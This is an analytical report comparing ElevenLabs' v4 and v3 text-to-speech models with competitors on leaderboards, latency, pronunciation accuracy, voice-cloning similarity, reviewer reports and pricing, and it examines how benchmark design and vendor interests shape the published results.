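Companies can also alter the benchmark's texts before testing their models. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Fish Audio's model beat GPT-4o mini TTS 82% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro had rewritten every text before the model read it. That figure measures the speech model and the rewriting together. On Hume AI's leaderboard, which uses human ratings, GPT-4o mini TTS is slightly ahead of Fish Audio's S2 Pro, with 0.74 against 0.72. Both results can be correct because the tasks differ, but the 82% doesn't show how much better the model sounds. If ElevenLabs or anyone else publishes an EmergentTTS-Eval score for v4, readers should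 check whether someone added tags to the texts.

### Why the rankings disagree

The tests give very different pictures of v3:

| Test | Material | What counts as better | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Arena | Calls, conversation, explanation | More human | 11th of 12, secondhand | No confirmed score |
| Askable Labs, English | Emotional interview quotes | Overall preference | 7th of 15, September | 1st of 18, October |
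| Askable Labs, French | Emotional interview quotes | Overall preference | 1st, September | 1st, October |
| Vapi | Support lines in cloned voices | More human | 1st, score 98 | Not listed |
| Hume AI | Acting, instructions, hard content | Marks for separate abilities | 15th of 39 | 4th of 39 |
| Manku and colleagues | Difficult written texts | Choice by an AI judge | Not tested | Not tested |

Two blind tests ranked Inworld's TTS-1.5 Max and Eleven v3 in opposite orders. In May 2026, the Inworld model led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 1,210 points to v3's 1,178, according to a copy in OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026). By the Elo formula, listeners would choose the Inworld model over v3 about 55% of the time. On Vapi's November list, the Inworld model is 58 points below v3, which means listeners would choose v3 about 58% of the time.

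Voice choice alone could produce this reversal. Artificial Analysis's main ranking uses each company's own voices, while Vapi's index uses only clones, so a model that clones poorly ranks lower on Vapi's index. Manku and colleagues found that a model's win rate could change with the voice they picked for it.

Vapi's prompts contain false starts and trailing pauses. A model that does well on tidy paragraphs may read a line like "what we'll do is... let me just" poorly. Listeners hear the speech at phone quality, which removes much of the high-frequency detail that makes a clean studio voice attractive, so timing and intonation matter more.

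The best evidence that rankings depend on the material and the listeners comes from VOICE-H, where Askable used the same method in three languages. In September, v3 ranked first in French, seventh in English and eighth in Spanish, while Inworld's newer TTS-2 ranked third in Spanish and eighth in French. Native speakers notice a wrong accent or intonation that others would miss, and a model may have had less training in some languages.

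Results also depend on what listeners are asked. Listeners asked to pick the more human clip may reward a stumble or an audible breath, while those asked which clip they prefer may choose the cleaner one. This is probably one reason why human recordings are the standard to beat in Vapi's test and only ninth in Askable's, although the difference in recording quality must explain much of the gap.

Some of the disagreement between the tests is noise. Vapi's results don't separate its top four models with confidence, and neither do Askable's results in English. If a model ranks first in one test and fourth in another, the gap may not reflect a difference in quality.

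For the tests without a v4 result, v3's scores are a poor substitute. From v3 to v4, ElevenLabs rose six places in Askable's English test and eleven on Hume AI's list, while in French it was already first and could only extend its lead. These gains vary too much to predict v4's score on another test by adding a fixed amount to v3's. A customer who needs v4 for phone support could instead run a small version of Vapi's test by cloning one voice onto v3 Conversational and v4 Turbo, having the speaker record the same twenty lines, and asking colleagues to vote without knowing which is which.

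## Measurements of delay, pronunciation and voice similarity

The v3 alpha produced expressive speech, but it was too slow for live calls and misread many numbers. Preference votes can't show whether v4 still has these problems, because voters hear finished clips, which hide any delay, and may not notice when a fluent voice reads out the wrong price.

### Two delay figures for v4 Turbo

Staniszewski and Dabkowski give v4 Turbo a median inference latency of about 100 milliseconds and a median time to first speech of about 150 milliseconds. Inference latency covers only the model's processing time, while time to first speech runs until the listener hears speech. The latter presumably includes any silence at the start of the audio, since the chart's image file is named "Latency-with-silence".

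The silence at the start of generated speech can last longer than the model takes to produce the first audio. In an example from Artificial Analysis, the first audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but opens with 250 milliseconds of silence, so the listener waits 350 milliseconds to hear speech. Measuring only until the first audio arrives would give a delay of 100 milliseconds.

Coval, a company that tests voice agents, uses much the same definition:

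time to first audio = (arrival of first audio − start of request) + opening silence

In June 2026, Coval began counting the silence at the start of generated audio as part of a model's delay. The delay it measured for a model from the speech company Gradium rose from 171.9 to 429.6 milliseconds, although neither the model nor its servers had changed. The model had been sending a median of 225 milliseconds of silence before each line, according to Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model*. Gradium then trained a new model that starts with audible sound. In September, silence made up 28% of the delay across Coval's whole leaderboard.

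The launch post's chart shows v4 Turbo as the fastest model, but it doesn't establish that v4 Turbo is the fastest on the market. The chart puts the other models at 262 to 814 milliseconds. On 8 September, three rival models on Coval's board had medians below 150 milliseconds and four more were below 262, according to a copy of the board published by Gradium. Coval's figures are that low even though they include network delay. ElevenLabs either left these models out of its chart or got slower results for them.

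ElevenLabs also says that v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. That pause is about 208 milliseconds across ten languages, according to a 2009 study by Stivers and colleagues that Gradium cites. The comparison slightly favors v4 Turbo, because an agent's pause also includes the time it takes to detect that the caller has finished and for its language model to start writing a reply.

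### Delay in outside tests

Coval's September figures predate v4, but they show how ElevenLabs' documented latencies translate into waiting time:

| Model | Inference latency (ElevenLabs) | Time to first speech (ElevenLabs) | Time to first audio (Coval, 8 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 Turbo | about 100 ms | about 150 ms | not yet released |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | about 165 ms | not given | 320 ms |
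| Flash v2.5 | about 100 ms | not given | 185 ms |

In Coval's test, network delay and silence added about 85 milliseconds to Flash's documented figure and 155 to v3 Conversational's. If they added similar amounts to v4 Turbo's 100 milliseconds, Coval would measure roughly 185 to 255. That is slower than the advertised 150 but clearly faster than v3 Conversational. Callers used to wait 135 milliseconds longer for an expressive ElevenLabs model than for Flash, and v4 Turbo has probably removed at least half of that difference.

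A median may not reveal occasional slow replies, which callers notice. v3 Conversational was fairly steady, with 95% of its requests taking 393 milliseconds or less, compared with 696 milliseconds or less for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. Coval's times don't include opening a connection, which adds 50 to 200 milliseconds if the agent does it for every reply.

Artificial Analysis times v4, v4 Turbo, v3 and v3 Conversational under the same conditions. It sends each model 12 scored prompts a day, from 20 to 700 characters long, and its headline figure is the mean over the past week. A few very slow replies raise this mean more than they would raise Coval's median. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* had four days of measurements for the ElevenLabs models, or about 48 requests each, and seven days for the other 21 models.

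v4 Turbo is faster than v4, and any loss of sound quality is apparently too small to affect listeners' votes in the Controlled Voice Arena. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a technical report from the video company HeyGen, includes the Arena's ratings for 9 October. v4 Turbo had 1,166 points and v4 had 1,162, each with a margin of error of about 15 points.

### Numbers, codes and names

Reeve reports an overall error rate of 4.9% on numbers and symbols for the finished v3, with large differences between categories. Errors fell from 45.6% to 3.9% on web and email addresses, from 17.9% to zero on ISBNs and from 23.8% to 6.9% on mathematical expressions. Some of the corrected mistakes would have been serious for a business. For example, the older version read ¥250,000 as 25,000 yen.

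The live variant of v3, v3 Conversational, did less well in a test by Gradium, a competitor. Gradium reports that in August 2026 the model passed 65.4% of difficult cases, such as codes and email addresses, compared with 75.1% for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and 81.0% for Gradium's own model. A sentence fails if the model gets any part of it wrong, which lowers every score. A model that reads each difficult item correctly 92% of the time would pass only about 66% of sentences with five such items (0.92⁵). Gradium designed the test and came first in it, so the gap between Cartesia and ElevenLabs is more informative than Gradium's lead.

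Artificial Analysis has no model of its own to promote, and its Pronunciation Robustness test covers four kinds of difficulty:

- words whose pronunciation depends on the context, such as "wound" in "a bandage that is wound"
- shorthand, such as 6'2" or Chapter XVII
- exact sequences, such as the file name .env.local
- names and specialist terms, such as Arkansas or façade

Every model reads the same sentences in one US English voice. At least three reviewers judge more than 95% of each model's clips. For each marked word or phrase, they answer whether the model pronounced it "naturally and correctly", and they can also say that they couldn't tell. The score is:

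score = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

A correct but awkward reading can lose marks. Artificial Analysis sends the text exactly as written, so the test measures how well a model reads without help. It doesn't measure v4's ability to read a name correctly when the user spells it in the phonetic alphabet, which may be more useful to a producer with a fixed script.

### Word error rate

Word error rate is the most common automatic measure of pronunciation. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and software compares the transcript with the script. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives the usual definition:

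word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the script

Suppose the script is "Please call me at nine tomorrow morning" and the transcript is "Please call at nine tomorrow warning". Compared with the seven-word script, the transcript has one deletion and one substitution, so the error rate is 2/7, or 29%. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

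On Coval's board in September, v3 Conversational had a word error rate of 4.3%, and only one of the other models that Gradium lists did better. Flash v2.5 had a rate of 6.5%. These figures are from a single day, and the rate for Gradium's model varied between 4.8% and 6.2% within a week, but the 2.2-point gap between the two ElevenLabs models is larger than that variation. So the expressive model, v3 Conversational, was slower than the plainer Flash v2.5 but apparently no less accurate.

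v3 Conversational also had a lower error rate than Gradium's and Cartesia's models on this board, yet it came last of the three in Gradium's test of difficult cases. Accuracy on ordinary sentences is a poor guide to how a model will read a booking code.

HeyGen tested v4 in ten languages, with 100 scripts in each. v4 had the lowest character error rate of the five systems tested, at 0.013%, or about one character in 8,000. HeyGen's own model had 0.015% and Cartesia's had 0.079%. HeyGen counted an error only when two AI systems agreed on it. One of them, Scribe v2, is ElevenLabs' own speech recogniser and might be unusually good at understanding ElevenLabs' voices. Any mistake it missed would not have been counted. HeyGen also concludes that scores this low no longer distinguish the systems.

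Many of the errors that remain in such tests come from the measurement. Gradium reports that when its staff checked the errors on a similar benchmark by hand, almost all came from the recogniser, typos in the scripts, or software that treated two spellings of the same thing as different. Cartesia warns that a strong recogniser can also hide errors by guessing unclear words from their context, so a mumbled line can get a perfect score.

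### How software measures voice similarity

To measure how closely a clone resembles the original speaker, researchers run both recordings through a speaker encoder and compare the two lists of numbers that it produces. If the lists are *a* and *b*, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical lists score 1. Two genuine recordings of the same person score lower, because people never sound exactly the same twice. How much lower depends on the encoder, so scores from different encoders are not comparable, as *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) points out.

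*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) describes a measure that is easier to interpret, the equal error rate. Software uses similarity scores to tell clones from genuine recordings of the speaker. Its equal error rate is the share of clones it mistakes for genuine recordings when it is set to mistake the same share of genuine recordings for clones. A rate of 0% means that the software can always tell them apart, and 50% means that it does no better than chance.

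The benchmark site tts-bench measures time to first speech and publishes automatic scores for paid services, including ElevenLabs, on a separate board from the open models. It calls automatic scores "backstops" and treats human votes as the ground truth. HeyGen's results for v4 support this approach.

### Does v4 have "by far the best voice similarity"?

Dabkowski has claimed that v4 has "by far the best voice similarity". HeyGen's tests don't support this claim if it is a comparison with competitors. The researchers cloned the same recordings with each system and used software to measure similarity on 331 English cases. In a separate test of 245 cases in five languages, paid listeners heard two clones and ten seconds of the original, and chose the clone closer to the original. Listeners also chose which voice they would prefer as the narrator of a whole lesson. The table gives the listener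 results on the Elo scale, with one of HeyGen's settings fixed at 1,000.

| System | Similarity by software | Similarity by listeners | Choice as narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen, copying the whole recording | 0.757 | 1,144 | 904 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.745 | 1,141 | 836 |
| HeyGen, copying the voice only | 0.739 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eleven v4 | 0.712 | 1,060 | 935 |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 0.567 | 1,032 | 896 |

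HeyGen sells its own voice cloning, so it has an interest in coming first. It has much less reason to favour Cartesia over ElevenLabs, and Cartesia's clones were closer to the original voice than ElevenLabs' on both measures. In the direct comparison, listeners who had a preference chose Cartesia's clone over v4's 61.6% of the time.

HeyGen's customers recorded a sample on its site, listened to unlabelled clones of their own voice and picked one to use. With all three companies in the test, HeyGen got 41.7% of the 6,153 votes, Cartesia 35.3% and v4 23.0%. Among the votes for Cartesia or v4, Cartesia got 60.5%, close to the result from the paid listeners. These votes don't measure resemblance alone, because people choosing a voice to represent them may prefer a flattering clone to an accurate one. In a smaller study, 43 volunteers rated videos of themselves with each voice, and the difference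 between Cartesia and v4 was not statistically significant.

Recording quality probably explains part of v4's deficit in similarity. Most of the originals in the listening test were amateur recordings with noise and echo. When HeyGen's model copied the sound of the room as well as the voice, listeners found it closer to the original than the voice-only version in 72% of decided votes. Listeners therefore judge a system that cleans up the sound as less similar, even if it reproduces the voice perfectly. v4 beat Cartesia on clarity in 66% of decided votes, which fits ElevenLabs' claim of cleaner audio.

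Accent may have a similar effect. In 103 of the 245 cases, the original speaker spoke a different language from the script's. Over the whole test, v4 beat Cartesia on native accent in 75% of decided votes. This is some of the best outside evidence for ElevenLabs' claim about accents, but v4 may have received fewer votes for similarity because it lost the original speaker's accent.

HeyGen used default settings and made each clone from a single recording. A user might get a closer match by raising v4's similarity or clone strength setting, or by paying for a professional clone. HeyGen also didn't test v3, so Dabkowski could still be right if he was comparing v4 with ElevenLabs' earlier models.

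The software gave v4 a lower similarity score than HeyGen's voice-only setting, but listeners chose v4 as closer to the original in 57% of decided votes. The two tests used different recordings, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a gap of 0.03 in similarity score is clearly not a reliable guide to what people hear.

### Why strong emotion can worsen both scores

A flat, careful reading is easy for a speech recogniser to transcribe and stays close to a calm voice sample, so it can score very well on word error rate and voice similarity even if it is unsuitable for an emotional passage such as a death scene.

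Whispering, sobbing and shouting change the sounds that a recogniser relies on. Cartesia notes that if a recogniser is weak on expressive speech, its mistakes are wrongly attributed to the speech model. Speech models also make errors of their own. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026) tested two open models on 3,000 emotional lines, and both had word error rates of about 3.7%, largely because some takes had garbled sound or missing words. A tester who finds a higher error rate for v4 on emotional lines would have to listen to the clips to find out whether v4 or the recogniser made the errors.

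Similarity scores may have the same weakness. *Diagnose, Then Refine* compared its emotional clips with a neutral recording of the speaker. If the encoder responds to delivery as well as identity, a low score in such a comparison could reflect the emotion the user asked for, an unwanted change in the voice, or both. To test whether v4 preserves a voice in a whisper, a tester should compare the clone's whisper with a recording of the real person whispering.

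Software that scores emotion directly isn't yet reliable. One popular method compares two recordings using an encoder trained to recognise emotions. *The False Resonance* (2026) found that this method's scores don't reliably match human judgments of whether the recordings express the same emotion. The paper also warns that developers who rely on such a metric may train models to copy the speaker and the wording instead of the emotion.

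HeyGen's researchers first rewarded their model for intelligible speech and a close match to the speaker's voice. Those rewards don't directly measure emphasis, rhythm or emotion, so the researchers added another round of training in which an AI judge, and later human listeners, chose the more expressive takes.

Expression and accuracy don't have to conflict, however. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* reports that training for low word error and high voice similarity cut the error rate from 5.41% to 5.01% in nine languages. Further training for realism cut it to 4.86% and raised similarity more than the first stage had. Realistic speech isn't necessarily emotional, but the result makes it plausible that v4 could be both more expressive than v3 and at least as accurate. To check, a tester could give both models the same difficult sentences, first without tags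 and then with [whispers] or [angry], and have people count the misread words.

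## Reports from reviewers, developers and customers

Detailed hands-on reports about v4 are scarce. Much of the early coverage repeats ElevenLabs' own figures, and some reviewers earn money when readers become customers.

### What the reviews are based on

Webrazzi covered v4 the day after the launch and repeated ElevenLabs' figures for languages and cloning. The article doesn't show how good a ten-second clone sounds.

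Emonarc's *ElevenLabs vs Murf AI* (10 November 2026) rates ElevenLabs as the stronger choice for realism and emotional range. The editors worked from the two companies' documentation, pricing pages and product updates, so the verdict on realism mostly repeats ElevenLabs' own claims. The site may also earn a commission on purchases.

*ElevenLabs Review 2026* (Cochard, 2026) covers v4 by name. Cochard runs Hack'celeration, an agency that sells ElevenLabs services and training. The review calls ElevenLabs "the most natural text-to-speech we compared", but it compares it with products such as Murf and Descript, not with v3. Its claims about v4 (the languages, the tags, the speed of v4 Turbo) match the launch announcement, and it doesn't describe any script that Cochard tried.

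The overall score of 4.2 out of 5 matches the average of five scores: 4.3 for ease of use, 3.9 for value, 4.8 for features, 3.4 for support and 4.4 for integrations. None of these specifically measures how the voice sounds or how well it follows directions, so the overall score would hardly change if v4 were much better or slightly worse than v3.

Cochard also summarises 15 public user reviews, which average 3.7. The dated ones are from May 2026, four months before v4 came out, so they are more useful as a baseline than as opinions of the current model. Users already praised the clear voices and faithful clones. Most of their complaints were about a crowded interface, confusing charges and slow customer service, which a new speech model can't fix.

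One user reported delays of up to four seconds with a voice agent. Cochard blames the language model that writes the replies. ElevenLabs' figures support this explanation, since they show that replacing v3 Conversational with v4 Turbo saves about 65 milliseconds, less than 2% of a four-second wait.

### Repeated takes and long recordings

ElevenLabs admits that v4's tags can fail, and Askable's raters called v4 over the top much more often than flat. Published user reports are too few to show how often either problem occurs in ordinary work, or whether it is worse in some languages.

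Informal comparisons with v3 can mislead if they count clicks on the Generate button rather than takes. According to Cochard, v3 returns two takes per click. If each take is usable 60% of the time, and the takes are independent, at least one of the two is usable 84% of the time. If v4 returns a single take per click, it could be noticeably more reliable per take and still seem worse to someone who has just switched.

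The number of takes also affects the bill. On the website, users get two free regenerations if they leave the text, voice and model unchanged, stay on the page and act within two hours. Through the API, every take costs money. The cost of a usable minute is then:

cost per usable minute = price per minute / share of takes that are usable

At eight cents a minute, each usable minute of speech costs 16 cents if half the takes are usable and about 11 cents if three quarters are. A modest improvement in reliability would therefore save a producer more than most discounts do, but nobody has published the share of usable takes for v3 or v4.

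Cochard warns that the voice can drift from chapter to chapter in audiobooks. The review cites unnamed "field reports" and doesn't tie the problem to v4, so the warning may apply to an older model. Cochard suggests generating short blocks and comparing each one with a saved reference clip.

The company's own documentation provides better evidence. ElevenLabs recommends v4 for audiobooks, but the same entry advises customers who want "the most stable long-form output" to use Multilingual v2, a model from 2023. The entry also gives v4's limit of 100,000 characters, which ElevenLabs introduced only in late November, so someone had edited it recently and the advice is less likely to be left over from the v3 period.

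The company probably wouldn't send customers to a three-year-old model unless it still did something better. Its advice is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that v4 keeps speech consistent through audiobooks. Both statements could be true if "stable" refers to pace or stray noises rather than the speaker's identity. A producer would be wise to test a few shorter recordings before generating 100 minutes in a single request.

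### Moving a cloned voice from v3

Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a dated copy of the company's changelog, shows that fine-tuning for v4 reached every customer workspace on 2 November, five weeks after the launch. Owners of existing professional clones have to start the new training themselves. Anyone who tried their professional clone on v4 in October may therefore have heard only its instant version, so an early complaint that a voice had changed would not be a fair test of v4's fine-tuned clones.

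The clone strength setting, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how closely v4 follows the recordings behind a professional clone. Releasebot gives 0 as the recommended value for most uses. In dialogue requests, the setting also determines whether v4 treats the voice as a professional or an instant clone. If 0 selects the instant version, as seems likely, ElevenLabs is advising most customers not to use their fine-tuning. Perhaps the instant version is more expressive, since the company gave that as a reason to choose it at launch.

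ElevenLabs has changed the fallback order for v3 Conversational in its voice agents, which gives indirect evidence of how well voices carry over between models. The new order starts with v4 Turbo and leaves out ordinary v3, "so the voice no longer changes mid-call", according to the company. Callers had evidently heard the voice change when an agent switched between these two v3 models. ElevenLabs seems to consider v4 Turbo the closer match to v3 Conversational, which is mildly reassuring for businesses that want to move their agents to v4 Turbo.

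### Customers and later products

Murphy names Yahoo, Westgate and KPN as users of ElevenAgents, the company's platform for voice agents, but doesn't identify the speech model they use. ElevenLabs also counts five of the world's ten largest technology companies, five of the ten largest insurers and four of the ten largest telecoms companies as users. It published those figures two days after releasing v4, in a post about its $22 billion valuation, so it must have won nearly all of these customers with earlier models.

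According to Staniszewski and Dabkowski, ElevenLabs optimised v4 Turbo and ElevenAgents as one system. Praise from a named v4 Turbo customer would therefore be as hard to interpret as praise for Expressive Mode.

Realtime Translation, which ElevenLabs opened to enterprise customers in October, is the clearest example of a later product that uses v4. According to Releasebot, it translates speech while the person is still talking and reads the translation aloud with v4 Turbo unless the developer chooses v3 or Flash v2.5.

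*Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents two ready-made voice agents, v1 Mini and v1 Max. ElevenLabs chooses the speech recogniser, language model and text-to-speech model in each and tunes them together. Kim doesn't name the text-to-speech model, but it is probably from the v4 generation. The agents support more than 90 languages, as v4 does, while v3 supports about 70. According to ElevenLabs, they also have a clone strength slider, a setting the company introduced for v4 voices.

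The results for Eleven Realtime are weak evidence about v4. On a test of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, v1 Max answered 98.8% correctly and v1 Mini 75.9%, a gap unrelated to the voice. v1 Max started speaking after 0.57 seconds on average. If it uses v4 Turbo, that model's documented processing time would account for less than a fifth of the delay.

v4 would also be the obvious candidate for the fine-tuning service that Staniszewski promised at the New York summit in November, but Murphy doesn't name the model.

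On 7 September, ElevenLabs made v3 the default speech model in its command-line tool. It released v4 three weeks later, and the sample code for new developers now uses v4. ElevenLabs continues to sell v3 and was still fixing problems with v3 projects in Studio in November.

### Price and defaults

For the first two weeks after launch, ElevenLabs priced v4 at $22 per million characters and v4 Turbo at $11. The standard prices are $80 and $40, according to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*. The company estimates that a million characters is about 1,000 minutes of speech. The August prices in the table come from Artificial Analysis.

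| Model | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | not yet released | $80 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | not yet released | $40 |
| Eleven v3 | $100 | $80 |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | not given | $40 |
| Multilingual v2 | $100 | $80 |
| Flash v2.5 | $50 | $40 |

v4 is therefore 20% cheaper than v3 was in the summer, but v3 itself now costs the same as v4. A ten-hour audiobook of about 600,000 characters costs $48 with either model. During the launch offer, v4 would have read it for about $13.

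The offer briefly put v4 in the same price range as some of its strongest competitors. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS at $18.30 per million characters and Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max at $26. Speechify's Simba 3.2, the leader at the time, cost $10. If those prices still hold, v4 now costs eight times as much as Simba.

A low introductory price attracts people who want to try the model, and some will stay because moving what they have built to another service means rewriting scripts and recloning voices. A surge of use in October would therefore show that $22 was attractive, while continued use in November might partly reflect the difficulty of switching. ElevenLabs ran another promotion late that month, offering up to 55% off subscriptions or a first month for $1, next to a banner for v4 on its *ElevenCreative* page.

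On the website, every model costs one credit per character, so users save nothing by staying with v3 or choosing v4 Turbo. Cochard notes that v4 is available on every plan, including the free one, which covers about ten minutes of audio a month.

Defaults can raise usage even among people who never compare models. Because v4 Turbo is now the default voice model for new agents, a business that creates an agent without changing the settings becomes a v4 customer, as does a developer who copies the sample code. Failed v3 Conversational calls that switch to v4 Turbo add a little more, since they also count as v4 Turbo usage.

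The price list may also influence buyers by making v4 Turbo's speed advantage look larger than it is. It gives v3 Conversational's latency as about 280 milliseconds, while ElevenLabs' documentation gives about 165. With v4 Turbo at 100 milliseconds, the reduction is almost two thirds using the first figure and about 40% using the second. The price list also still has the old figure of about 75 milliseconds for Flash, which would make Flash faster than v4 Turbo.

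The defaults are still some evidence that v4 Turbo is reliable. ElevenLabs can see failed calls and customer complaints that outsiders can't, and it would lose business if it put an unreliable model into every new agent. But it may also have chosen v4 Turbo because the model is cheaper to run, or because supporting fewer old models saves work.

ElevenLabs has not published usage figures for v4. The most informative figures would cover customers who chose to switch from v3 to v4 for the same kind of work. Both models cost $80, so a customer who tries v4 on a new chapter and then redoes the earlier ones with it probably prefers how it sounds.
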